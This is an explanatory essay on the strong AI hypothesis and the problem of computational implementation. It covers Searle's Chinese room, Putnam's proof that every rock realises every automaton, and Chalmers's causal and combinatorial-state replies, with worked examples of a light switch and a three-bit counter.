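# The strong AI hypothesis: which physical systems count as running a program, and what the extreme version claims

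## What the strong AI hypothesis says and what it leaves undefined

The strong AI hypothesis is the claim that running the right program is sufficient for having a mind, whatever the machine is made of. The American philosopher John Searle named the view "strong AI" in a 1980 article that attacked it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about it ever since, mostly over whether a program could ever be enough for a mind. But the hypothesis also depends on a less famous question, which is when a physical object counts as running a program. It is surprisingly hard to say why a laptop does and a brick presumably doesn't. Without an answer, nobody can tell which objects would have minds if the hypothesis were true.

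### Searle's definitions

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished strong AI from a more cautious position he called weak AI. On the weak view, the computer is a tool for studying the mind. A psychologist can write a program that models some ability and use the results to test a theory more precisely than words alone would allow. On the strong view, "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind" that literally understands things and has other mental states. Searle added that, for supporters of strong AI, such a program also explains how people think.

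His example was the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people say no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's programs could fill similar gaps because they stored information about restaurants. Supporters of weak AI can admire this as a model of how people read, while supporters of strong AI hold that the machine understood the story.

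In *Can Computers Think?* (1984), Searle stated the view more generally. He wrote that, according to strong AI, "any physical system whatever" with the right program and the right inputs and outputs would have a mind in exactly the sense that people have minds. Even a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills would have to have thoughts and feelings if it ran the right program, because on this view having them is nothing more than implementing the program. Searle returned to the words "have to" in a 1990 *Scientific American* article, *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, where he complained that the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland had mistaken strong AI for the modest suggestion that computers might turn out to think. Strong AI claims that the right program is sufficient for a mind, so a single case of that program running without a mind would refute it, but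 not the weaker suggestion.

Searle introduced strong AI in 1984 as the most extreme version of the popular view that the mind resembles a computer. He called it extreme in comparison with the view that the analogy is merely useful. A position that drops every limit on what counts as running a program goes further, and the name "extreme version" is better reserved for it.

### The Chinese room

The hypothesis is famous because of Searle's argument against it, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is probably the most widely discussed in cognitive science since the Turing test. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers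 as good as a native speaker's. He is running a program for understanding Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it has nothing that he lacks. He later gave the reasoning as three premises: programs are purely formal (they have syntax), minds have contents (they have semantics), and syntax is not sufficient for semantics. From these he concluded that no program is sufficient for a mind. The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that no part of the system lay outside him, and he would still understand nothing. This has not persuaded his opponents, and the Internet Encyclopedia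 of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the debate as inconclusive.

Nearly everyone grants that the man in the Chinese room runs the program. Searle's 1990 list of objections includes one exception, the reply that a conscious person who goes through the steps is not implementing a program. He spent little time on it, but it shows that even the Chinese room argument depends on some view of what running a program involves.

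### Claims that people confuse with it

Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, accused Searle of conflating several theses under one name and labeled them separately. "Possible AI" is the thesis that computers can think or someday will, and "Actual AI" that some already do. "Essential AI" identifies thinking with the right kind of computing, so a system thinks if and only if it computes in the right way. Hauser used "cognitivism" for the separate idea that programs explain human thought.

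From here on, the strong AI hypothesis means one half of Essential AI, the claim that running the right program produces a mind. The other half is the claim that all thinking is computation, and a person can accept either without the other. Someone might believe that human brains think by a process no program captures, but that a suitable program would produce a different sort of mind. Someone else might believe that every thinker computes, but that computing also needs a body, or a history of contact with the world, before it amounts to thought. Searle's own wording often covers both halves, as when he wrote in The New York Review of Books that on this theory minds simply are very complex computer programs. Chalmers (2012) separated the issues more carefully in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993. His thesis of "computational sufficiency" is that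 the right computational structure suffices for a mind, and his thesis of "computational explanation" is that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognition and behaviour. He defended both on the grounds that a computation can specify a general pattern of causal organisation and that having a mind depends on such a pattern.

Strong AI is a functionalist view, on which intelligent behaviour must come from the right internal procedures, whereas a behaviourist holds that acting intelligently is all there is to intelligence. Two machines could give identical answers to every question while running quite different programs, and the hypothesis might then imply that one has a mind and imply nothing about the other. Searle blurred this distinction a little by saying that supporters of strong AI treat the Turing test, in which a machine passes if an expert cannot tell its performance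 from a person's, as a scientific test for success. Some did, but the hypothesis doesn't require it. Someone who accepts the hypothesis could consistently regard conversation as poor evidence about which program is running.

The strong AI hypothesis can also be mistaken for a forecast that machines will reach human-level ability. In February 1998 somebody on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in future technology, proposed a poll on the hypothesis. Stirling Westrup (1998) replied that he believed in it if the phrase meant human-level ability, though he expected this to be harder to achieve than most people thought. Hal Finney (1998), a programmer and regular contributor to the list, then gave the meaning that philosophers use, which is that executing a certain type of program produces consciousness, whatever the nature of the computer. He noted that nobody yet knew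 of an example of such a program. On Finney's definition, the hypothesis could be true even if nobody ever wrote the program, and human-level AI could arrive without having a mind. Searle himself allowed that machines might think even if strong AI was false. He left open whether someone could build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, provided that it duplicated the relevant causal powers of the brain and did not rely on the program alone.

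Finney's definition is about consciousness, whereas Searle wrote mainly about understanding in 1980. Understanding may not require consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Chinese room points out that one could hold that a program creates understanding without creating any experience. Finney also left out the condition about the right inputs and outputs, which makes Finney's definition stronger because it covers a program that runs in complete isolation from the outside world.

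### Programs, states and mappings

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a person could follow without understanding their purpose, like the school method for long division. A program is an algorithm written as rules that a machine can follow. In his early theory, the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following simple rules such as "print a 0 and move one square to the left". In principle, a machine of this kind can perform any task that can be done by following explicit rules.

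Algorithms and Turing machines are abstract. *Computational Implementation* (2016) describes such models as having no location in space or time and causing nothing. A laptop has a location and physical effects, such as giving off heat. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation when the system really runs a program. The mathematics of computation does not explain this relation.

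A finite-state automaton is the simplest abstract machine to think about. Chalmers specifies one by listing its possible inputs, internal states and outputs, and giving a rule for every pair of state and input. Each rule has the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), which means that if the machine is in state S and receives input I, it moves to state S′ and produces output O′. Each state is only a label with no inner structure, and the rules fix everything else about it.

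A physical state is the complete condition of an object at a moment, including the position and motion of every particle. A mapping is a rule that assigns computational states to a system's physical states. Since an object passes through a continuous range of physical states and an automaton may have only two states, the mapping has to assign many physical states to the same computational state, and it may leave others out.

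### A light switch as an automaton

A push-button light switch turns a lamp on with one press and off with the next. Inside the switch, a metal strip either touches a contact, which closes the circuit and lights the lamp, or is separated from it.

The automaton has two internal states, A and B, and two inputs, 0 and 1. The example omits outputs because it doesn't need them. Input 1 switches the machine to the other state, and input 0 leaves the state unchanged. If the machine starts in A, it will be in A after an even number of 1s and in B after an odd number, so it computes whether the number of 1s it has received is odd or even.

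To connect the two, divide time into seconds, suppose that nobody presses more than once in a second, and look at the strip at the end of each. The mapping f is then:

- f(strip apart from the contact) = A
- f(strip touching the contact) = B
- f(no press during the second) = 0
- f(one press during the second) = 1

The mapping assigns every physical state with a gap to A, regardless of the gap's exact width or the metal's temperature. It skips the instants when the strip is moving between positions. The remaining step is to check the switch against the automaton's four rules.

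| Strip before | During the second | Strip after | Rule of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| apart | no press | apart | (A, 0) → A |
| apart | one press | touching | (A, 1) → B |
| touching | no press | touching | (B, 0) → B |
| touching | one press | apart | (B, 1) → A |

Every physical change matches a rule. Suppose the strip starts apart and the presses over five seconds correspond to the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The strip's states at the end of each second are touching, touching, apart, touching, touching, which the mapping turns into B, B, A, B, B. The automaton ends in B, which is correct because the number of presses, three, is odd.

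A garden gate that changes between open and shut at each push would run the same automaton under a similar mapping, and "whatever the machine consists of" means only this in the hypothesis. If we swap the labels, so that "touching" maps to A and "apart" to B, the switch still obeys all four rules. So even here more than one mapping works, and the switch's physical properties give no reason to prefer either.

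### The simplest definition of implementation

The light switch example suggests a general definition. A physical system runs a program if there is a mapping f from its physical states (or groups of them) to the program's states under which its physical changes match the program's steps. This means that whenever the program has a step from s₁ to s₂, and the system is in a physical state p₁ with f(p₁) = s₁, the system must next enter some physical state p₂ with f(p₂) = s₂. For a machine with inputs, like the switch, the same condition applies to each pair of state and input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces this idea, now known as the simple mapping account, to papers that the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s.

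This account is attractive because it explains how an abstract program can apply to a concrete thing and why the same program can run on very different hardware. It also does not rely on designers or users. This suits the hypothesis, because a brain has no designer, and a supporter of strong AI would not want the existence of a mind to depend on someone's opinion of the machine.

The problem with the definition is the phrase "some mapping". The mapping for the switch grouped physical states that plainly had something in common, and anyone could have written it down before the first press. But the definition would also accept a mapping that grouped physical states with nothing in common, or one worked out afterwards from a record of what the object had done. Several philosophers, including Putnam, have argued that with this much freedom nearly every object runs nearly every program.

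In 1984, Searle remarked that the pen on his desk could count as a digital computer with a very boring program, "Stay there," but he dismissed this as a trivial sense of the term. He no longer considered it trivial by the time he gave his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* There he asked under what physical conditions two systems implement the same program, found little agreement among the people who should have known, and admitted that his original argument had assumed the matter was unproblematic. The question is still unsettled. Kersten (2026), reviewing a recent book on physical computation, writes that it is harder than one might expect to justify distinguishing a laptop or a brain from a rock or a bucket of water.

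In *Computability of consciousness*, a message to the Extropians list, Finney (1999) set out three statements that all seem true but cannot all be true together: (1) whether a system is running a given program is a matter of interpretation, (2) any conscious being can come into existence through the running of the proper program, and (3) whether a given conscious being exists is an objective matter. The second is essentially the strong AI hypothesis. Anyone who accepts it and also thinks that the existence of a mind is an objective matter has to deny that running a program is a matter of interpretation. That requires a rule for picking out the admissible mappings, the ones that show a system really runs a program. Neither Searle's definitions of strong AI nor Finney's own 1998 definition contains such a rule.

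## Why a permissive mapping lets any object run any program

If every mapping is allowed, an object runs a program whenever someone can match its physical states to the program's states in the right order. Ian Hinckfuss, John Searle and Hilary Putnam each argued that such a match is easy to find, even for objects that nobody would call computers. Philosophers call these triviality arguments. If they succeed, "this object runs that program" is true of nearly every object and nearly every program, so it gives us almost no information about the object. Hinckfuss offered little more than a suggestive picture, Searle stated a general principle, and Putnam gave a proof.

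### The pail and the wall

In a discussion at a 1978 conference, the Australian philosopher Hinckfuss gave the example of a pail of water standing in the sun. The water warms unevenly, currents form, and vast numbers of molecules collide. As Shagrir recounts in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Hinckfuss's point was that if the pail's states are grouped in a suitable way, the pail has the functional organisation of a human being. Functional organisation is the pattern in which a system's states lead to one another, whatever those states consist of, so if that pattern is enough for a mind, the pail has a mind.

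William Lycan, whose 1981 paper put the pail into print, took it to show what could happen by luck. So much is going on in the water that it might by chance take on a person's functional organisation for a short while. A supporter of strong AI could accept that a pail might have a mind for a second by an extraordinary coincidence, just as a person could form by chance out of drifting atoms. The pail is a problem for the definition of implementation only if sorting its physical states into program states is enough to produce a match without luck, since any busy object would then do.

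In his 1990 address, Searle argued more generally that every object is a digital computer under some description, given the standard textbook definition of computation. He also argued that for every program, there is some sufficiently complex object that runs it under some description. For example, he claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as WordStar. By this reasoning, a big enough wall would run any program, including any program that a brain runs.

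Searle also explained why this problem affects computers and not other machines. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but it is defined by the physical effect it produces, so nobody thinks one could be made out of pigeons. A computer is defined only by 0s and 1s and the steps between them, and anything can stand for a 0 or a 1. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested that a group of pigeons could run a program if trained to peck in the right pattern. Supporters of the computational view liked this freedom because it meant that minds did not need neurons. Searle replied that the same freedom also seems to let any object run every program.

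Searle did not show that the wall contains the pattern. *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?*, an account of a talk by the philosopher Mark Sprevak, treats the claim as plausible given how many atoms a wall has, then gives Putnam's argument for it. Searle also limited his claim to "sufficiently complex" objects, and did not say that a pebble runs every program. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, separates the modest claim that every object runs a large number of programs from the extreme claim that every object runs every program. He thinks the modest claim is much harder to deny, and that it already shows that no single description of what an object computes is the correct one. But even if strong AI is true, the modest claim does not imply that a rock has a mind, because a rock could run a million programs without running the program for a mind.

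### Putnam's theorem

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam set out to prove the extreme claim that every ordinary open system realises (his word for "implements") every finite automaton. An open system exchanges energy with its surroundings, as a rock does. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) went through the proof in detail to answer it.

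The theorem concerns finite-state automata without inputs or outputs. Once you know where such an automaton starts, you know everything it will do.

Putnam needed two assumptions about physics. The important one, which he called the principle of noncyclical behaviour, is that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state at two different times. He argued that radiation and gravity from some natural clock reach every ordinary object and leave it in a slightly different state at every moment. Chalmers notes that signals from several sources might cancel out and let an object return to an earlier state, but he accepts the assumption because the theorem would be bad enough even if it covered only objects that never repeat a state. The other assumption, physical continuity, is that the fields acting on an object vary continuously. Putnam uses it only at the end of the proof.

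Take an automaton with two states, A and B, each of which leads to the other. If it starts in A and runs for seven steps, it must go through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam's method, applied to the rock, has four steps:

1. Divide the time into seven intervals of one minute.
2. Collect every total state that the rock passes through in the first minute, and call the collection s1. Do the same for the later minutes to get s2, s3 and so on up to s7. The rock is "in s1" whenever its total state belongs to that collection.
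3. Check that no total state belongs to two collections. By the principle of noncyclical behaviour none does, so no physical state will end up with two labels.
4. Define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and B as "s2 or s4 or s6".

This definition is the mapping. The table shows the result and a second mapping, which uses the same seven minutes for a three-state automaton that goes from P to Q to R and back to P.

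| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | P |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | Q |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | R |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | P |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | Q |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | R |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | P |

Within the seven minutes, the rock's states match every transition of both automata. The rock goes through the same states in both cases, and only their grouping changes for the second automaton, with P now meaning "s1 or s4 or s7".

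A more complicated program only requires more intervals. Since the rock is never in the same total state twice, we could divide the seven minutes into a trillion intervals of less than half a nanosecond each and match them to a trillion steps of a program for a human mind, if one exists. The method works even if that program has an enormous number of states.

So far the proof shows that the rock's states come in the right order. Putnam also wanted to show that being in A causes the rock to move into B. If someone with unlimited mathematical ability knew that the rock was in A at a certain moment and knew the conditions at its boundary, they could work out its total state, because continuity allows only one total state in A to fit those conditions. From that total state, the laws of nature and the boundary conditions from then on, they could calculate everything the rock does until 12:07,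 including its move into B. Chalmers regards the appeal to later boundary conditions as illegitimate, because being in A does not determine what the surroundings will do to the rock.

Many people will object to an earlier step, the treatment of "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" as a real state of the rock. The total states in s1 and s3 have nothing obvious in common, unlike the physical states that the light switch mapping grouped together. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude the mappings it should, and the line has to be objective if we use it to decide which things have minds. He also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states change with time. Putnam used the clock to pick out which total states belong to A, but after that A is a fixed collection. If the rock somehow got into one of those states at midnight, it would be in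 A.

A better complaint is that whoever writes the mapping has already done all the computation. To know which label s500 should get, you have to run the program yourself for 500 steps, so the rock contributes only a supply of distinct states. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes the point with a list of consecutive integers. By Putnam's method, you could label 1 as the starting condition of any Turing machine, 2 as the next condition, and so on, and the list would then count as running the machine. It is hard to believe that counting upwards carries out every computation. But the simple mapping account requires only that a mapping exists, however much effort it takes to produce.

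### When the program has inputs and outputs

The rock in the example received no input. Most useful programs take inputs and produce outputs, and Putnam recognised that his theorem could not simply be extended to them. We can label a rock's internal states however we like, but our purposes limit what can count as a question or an answer. A rock can't run a program for answering questions in Chinese, because nothing it does would count as an answer.

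Shagrir points out that this depends on what an input is. If inputs are also just abstract labels, a change in the breeze could count as a question, and the mapping could cover inputs much as it covers internal states. The rock is excluded only if inputs have to arrive through particular kinds of physical equipment, such as sense organs.

Putnam took inputs and outputs to be physically fixed and drew a narrower conclusion, that any object with the right input-output behaviour implements the automaton. Chalmers illustrates how strange this still is with two automata. One outputs zero whatever it receives. The other receives a number and does a long calculation to determine whether it is prime, but outputs zero at every step and at the end, whatever the answer. Their input-output behaviour is identical, so on Putnam's conclusion any object that implements the first would also implement the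 second, even if it does none of the arithmetic.

Suppose a box only ever outputs zero, and we give it the number 7. Like any ordinary object, it passes through a series of physical states without repeating itself. We can label s1 "has received 7", s2 "is dividing 7 by 2", s3 "is dividing 7 by 3", and so on until the calculation is finished. Each label follows from the previous one by the rules of the prime-testing automaton, and every output is the zero that those rules require. By Putnam's reasoning, the box has tested whether 7 is prime.

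The same would apply to minds. If a machine behaves exactly as a person does, it runs whatever program the person's brain runs, because we can always label its internal states to fit. By Putnam's result, two machines that behave alike cannot differ in the programs they run, since each runs every program that would produce the behaviour. He concluded that "'functionalism', if it were correct, would imply behaviorism!" Functionalists had hoped that the internal steps would matter as well as the behaviour.

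If the strong AI hypothesis requires the right inputs and outputs, as Searle's 1984 version did, it does not imply that a rock has a mind. But the program then adds nothing to the behaviour, and the hypothesis becomes the view that behaving like a person is enough for having a mind. Hal Finney's version had no such requirement, so it implies that the rock has a mind. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, describes the same choice for functionalism in general: a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or amounts to no more than a description of behaviour.

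### The dilemma for strong AI

For a program without inputs and outputs, the argument against strong AI is short:

1. There is a program such that anything that runs it has a mind.
2. An object runs a program if some mapping matches its physical changes to the program's steps.
3. For every ordinary object and every program, there is such a mapping.
4. So every rock runs the program for a mind.
5. So every rock has a mind.

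Premise 1 is the hypothesis itself, premise 2 is the simple mapping account, and premise 3 is Putnam's theorem. The rest follows by logic. Almost everyone believes that rocks have no minds, so almost everyone has to reject one of the premises. Chalmers says Putnam's result would force us to choose between giving up the hypothesis and embracing an extreme form of panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. It would be extreme because a rock would have every mind that a program can produce, including minds like yours and mine, and not just some dim awareness.

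The argument also applies to people. Shagrir notes that if Putnam is right, his own brain also runs every automaton, so he should have all possible minds at once. This is awkward even for someone unsure whether rocks have minds, because each of us seems to have only one mind.

Putnam gave up premise 1, even though his earlier work had helped to found functionalism. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, does the same for a different reason. He argues that computer science needs permissive mappings, because a universal machine can simulate machines whose internal structure is quite unlike its own. This would be impossible if a simulation had to share the structure of what it simulates. He therefore keeps the mappings and concludes that thinking is not computation. Schweizer also keeps the simple mapping account, and says that people should never have accepted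 the version of the computational theory of mind that it threatens.

Most replies reject premise 2 instead. *Computation in Context* (2024) reports that the simple mapping account is widely regarded as untenable. Schweizer sorts the proposed repairs into three groups. On semantic accounts, an object computes only if its states represent something. On causal accounts, each state must cause the next in a lawful way. Counterfactual accounts also require that the object would have made the program's other transitions had its state or input been different. Chalmers uses both causal and counterfactual conditions, though he found that any object containing a clock and a dial would satisfy them for automata without inputs. Other objections, including the one in the LessWrong post, rely on the complexity of the mapping.

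Schweizer suspects that some of these restrictions are special pleading. He argues that the demand for representation comes from philosophers of mind with a theory to protect, and that the mathematics of computation never required it. This criticism may be fair to some semantic accounts, but it is less convincing when applied to all restrictions, because engineers with no theory of mind to defend also don't think that walls run word processors.

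Premise 3 is harder to attack directly. If premise 2 allows any mapping at all, Putnam's method supplies one for every object that never repeats a state, and a critic would have to find ordinary objects that do repeat states. Chalmers's criticism of the proof works because he takes implementation to require a causal connection, which is a stricter standard than premise 2.

A small minority accept all three premises and the conclusion that every rock has a mind. Their position is consistent, and it is the extreme version of the hypothesis.

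None of these responses has won general agreement. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, list "triviality and counterfactual problems" among 14 objections and constraints that bear on consciousness in digital machines. They say it will take more philosophical and technical work to determine when two physical processes carry out the same algorithm.

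Searle himself wrote that it was "probably possible to block" the result about the wall with a tighter definition of computation, and that programmers and engineers are right to treat it as a quirk of Turing's original definitions. He mentioned unpublished work by Brian Smith, Vinod Goel and John Batali, which suggested that a realistic definition would emphasise causal relations among program states, whether people can program and control the mechanism, and how it is situated in the real world. The wall would presumably not meet such a definition, since nobody can load a new program into it or use it to write a letter. But Searle did not expect a tighter definition to save the computational view of the mind, because he held that an object computes only relative to an observer who interprets it.

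## Requiring the right causal structure

Chalmers agrees with Putnam that we can match a rock's states to an automaton's states in the right order, but he denies that this is enough for the rock to run the automaton. He accepts a mapping only if the object's physical states cause one another in the pattern that the program specifies, including the parts of the pattern that the object never goes through. His 1996 article on Putnam's rock develops this requirement in stages, because he found that the obvious way of stating it ruled out far less than he wanted.

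### The counterfactual condition

Suppose nobody touches the push-button light switch for an hour and the metal strip stays apart from the contact. Only one of the automaton's four rules, (A, 0) → A, applies during that hour. The switch still runs the whole automaton, because the strip would have moved if someone had pressed the button. A dummy switch with its button glued in place would have the same history without running the automaton.

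The counterfactual condition captures this difference. For an automaton without inputs, Chalmers requires that, for every transition P → Q in the program, if the object is in a physical state that maps to P, this causes it to enter a physical state that maps to Q. The "if" covers every way the object might get into the state. Under a weaker "if" found in logic textbooks, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so a rock would satisfy any rule about a state it never enters.

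Putnam's rock fails the condition even for the transitions it makes. Putnam needed outside influences to keep the rock from repeating a state, but those influences also make its path sensitive to small changes. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, suggests imagining that one extra photon had hit the rock, or that the Sun had been a centimetre further away. The rock might then have left A for a total state that the mapping doesn't cover. Putnam's proof applies only to the conditions that held between 12:00 and 12:07, so it gives no reason to expect the same sequence under others.

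The rock also lacks the right causal structure for transitions that it doesn't make. If Putnam's automaton had two more states, C and D, each leading to the other, a run that starts in A would never reach them, so Putnam's method would give them no physical states. We could pick some total state that the rock never entered and call it C, but we'd have no reason to think the rock would go from there into D. Chalmers says that Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton, which is the list of states from a single run.

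Putnam had already considered an objection based on counterfactuals. He replied that they depend on which imaginary situations are most similar to the real one, and that this similarity is hopelessly vague. Chalmers answers that Putnam was discussing a different counterfactual, whether the rock would still have entered B if it had *not* been in A. The condition requires only that the rock would enter B whenever it is in A, however it got there, and similarity doesn't matter. Chalmers compares this to the law of gravity, which would not be a law if it held only for seven minutes because of unusual surroundings.

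The condition remains somewhat vague. A laptop would not make the right transitions in a furnace, so the condition must allow some exceptions, and Chalmers leaves open whether to exclude extraordinary circumstances. Sprevak expects that what counts as reliable will vary with context. That matters little in engineering, but it is awkward if the existence of a mind depends on the answer. Other critics, including Bishop in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, reject the condition altogether because they doubt that transitions a system never makes could affect what it experiences.

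### A clock, a dial and a roll of paper

Chalmers then showed that a clock and a dial are enough to satisfy the condition for any automaton without inputs. A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays at whatever setting it is given.

In the example automaton, states A and B lead to each other, as do states C and D. The table labels each combination of clock and dial.

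| Clock | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| tick 1 | A | C |
| tick 2 | B | D |
| tick 3 | A | C |
| tick 4 | B | D |

Suppose the dial is at 1 throughout. The object goes through A, B, A, B, as before, but now reliably, because the clock would have kept ticking under other conditions too. The states C and D also have physical counterparts. If the dial had been at 2 on an odd tick, the object would have been in C, and on the next tick it would have been in D. An automaton with more separate sequences needs more dial settings. The last tick has no successor, a problem that Chalmers removes by letting the clock run forever.

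Most physical objects contain something that can serve as a dial, such as marks on a rock, and Sprevak points out that putting a wristwatch inside the object supplies both a clock and a dial. So the counterfactual condition helps little, because it only changes the conclusion from "every rock runs the program for a mind" to "every rock with a watch attached runs the program for a mind".

Chalmers attributes the problem to automata that take no inputs. In these, each state has only one possible successor, so the automaton is a line of states that ends in a loop, or a few such lines. A clock and a dial also have that structure. A person would have acted differently in different circumstances, and so does not have it. Chalmers says that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but would not be thinking.

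A clock is no longer enough once the next state depends on the input, because it ticks the same way whatever input arrives. But a system can still follow the rules by using what Chalmers calls an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. For example, a roll of paper could record each 0 or 1 sent to the light switch. We can say the roll is in state A if it contains an even number of 1s and in state B if it contains an odd number. A roll that reads 1, 0, 1 is in A. If a 1 arrives next, the roll will be in B, and if a 0 had arrived instead, it would have stayed in A. Although the paper only gets longer, it satisfies all four rules for every possible series of presses.

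Any object with an input memory and a dial implements every finite-state automaton with the same input-output behaviour. The box that always outputs zero can therefore test for primes after all, provided that it keeps a list of its inputs. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive, but writes that "it seems that we are stuck with it" for automata of this type. It would also mean that two people disposed to behave in exactly the same way would have the same mental states as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

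### A counter with and without parts

These tricks work because the states of a finite-state automaton are just labels, which we can attach to anything. Chalmers replaced the finite-state automaton with the combinatorial-state automaton, whose total state is a list of components. Each component has a few possible values and its own rule, which determines its next value from the current values of all the components and any inputs. In practice, a component usually depends on only a few others, as a neuron does. To implement such an automaton, an object must have a distinct physical region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of values.

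A three-bit counter, which counts from 0 to 7 and starts again, makes a good test because we can describe it in both ways.

| Number | As a finite-state automaton | As a combinatorial-state automaton (b2 b1 b0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S0 → S1 | 000 → 001 |
| 1 | S1 → S2 | 001 → 010 |
| 2 | S2 → S3 | 010 → 011 |
| 3 | S3 → S4 | 011 → 100 |
| 4 | S4 → S5 | 100 → 101 |
| 5 | S5 → S6 | 101 → 110 |
| 6 | S6 → S7 | 110 → 111 |
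| 7 | S7 → S0 | 111 → 000 |

As a finite-state automaton, the counter has eight states, labelled S0 to S7, that repeat in a loop. Any reliable clock runs it if we label the ticks in that order and start again after S7. The clock doesn't need a dial, because a single run visits every state.

As a combinatorial-state automaton, the counter has three components and three rules, where b′ means the next value of b:

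- b0′ = not b0
- b1′ = b1 xor b0
- b2′ = b2 xor (b1 and b0)

"Xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its two values is 1. In words, b0 changes at every step, b1 changes when b0 is 1, and b2 changes when both b1 and b0 are 1. Three levers in a row could implement this, with up for 1 and down for 0. A motor flips the first lever every second. A linkage makes the motor flip the second lever too if the first was up, and the third if the first and second were both up.

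We could try to treat a clock as this machine by saying that b0 is 1 when the clock is in S1, S3, S5 or S7, that b1 is 1 in S2, S3, S6 or S7, and that b2 is 1 from S4 to S7. The bits have the right values at every tick, but all three are read from the same clock hand, and Chalmers requires a separate physical region for each bit. He shows that without this requirement, any object that runs the finite-state version of a program would also run the combinatorial version.

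So suppose we use three clocks, one in each region, and start them together at tick 0. We read b0 from the first, b1 from the second and b2 from the third, using the same lists. The clocks will display 000, 001, 010 and so on. But the rules also have to hold for other combinations of physical states. If the second clock had started one tick ahead, the display would still have begun at 000, because b1 is 0 in both S0 and S1. At the next tick it would have shown 011, whereas the rules require 001.

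Relabelling the ticks wouldn't help either. The second clock's next position depends only on its present position, but the next value of b1 must also depend on b0. The combinatorial description therefore requires a physical connection from the region for b0 to the region for b1, and from both to the region for b2. The levers have these connections. The eight-label description can't express the requirement, because it can't represent one part changing while the others stay the same.

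Larger programs place many more demands on a physical system. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers considers an automaton with 1,000 components that have ten possible values each. It has 10^1000 states, each with a rule that selects one of 10^1000 possible successors. He calculates that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy all the rules with a probability of less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). This calculation does not settle the matter, because someone who wants to prove that a wall runs WordStar will not choose the mapping at random. The three clocks are better evidence, since no choice of mapping can make up for a missing connection.

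The change also lets Chalmers's account handle programs with no inputs or outputs, which versions of the strong AI hypothesis such as Finney's include. Someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed can still have a mind, and Chalmers can now say that this mind depends on how the parts of the brain affect one another. Every object still runs a trivial one-state program, and most run a two-state loop, but Chalmers considers this harmless as long as few objects run any given complex program.

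### False implementations with separate parts

Requiring separate regions does not rule out every false implementation. Chalmers himself described an exception. Applied to the counter, it gives each of the three regions a strip of paper with one digit on it. At every step, each region replaces its strip with a copy of all three strips joined together. Each new strip records what all three bits were, so we can work out each bit's next value and label the strips accordingly. This arrangement passes the test that the three clocks failed, because a change to one strip affects all the later ones. But the copying would be the same for any other program with three components, so only our labels make it a counter.

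The strips triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times their original length, and an automaton complex enough for a mind would have many more than three components. Chalmers estimated that such a system would reach the limits of the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's activity. He concluded that no realistic object could run the program for a mind in this way. He still wanted to exclude imaginary objects that could, perhaps by requiring that a uniform mechanism produce each transition or that the recorded information play a causal role, but he left the details to future work.

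The argument from size rules out fake implementations only for long or complicated computations. To fake one full cycle of the counter, each strip needs 3^8 = 6,561 digits, which any memory chip can hold. Brown (2012) argues in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation* that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations much like the ones Chalmers introduced these automata to avoid. Brown also objects that these automata represent algorithms poorly because they can perform any computation in a single step. The argument from size does not apply to a one-step computation, because the number of digits needed becomes huge only over many steps.

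Sprevak also argues that the account fails to block the triviality arguments and loses distinctions that matter to computer science. A Turing machine keeps the data on its tape separate from the control states that act on the data, but when Chalmers translates it into a combinatorial-state automaton, both become entries in one long list. The translation gives the same answers as the original machine but may not describe the same method. Matthias Scheutz criticised Chalmers's account in the same set of commentaries. Chalmers replied to all the commentaries in *The Varieties of Computation* (2012). Jacques Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* cites that reply among the works showing that the conditions still admit plainly false implementations.

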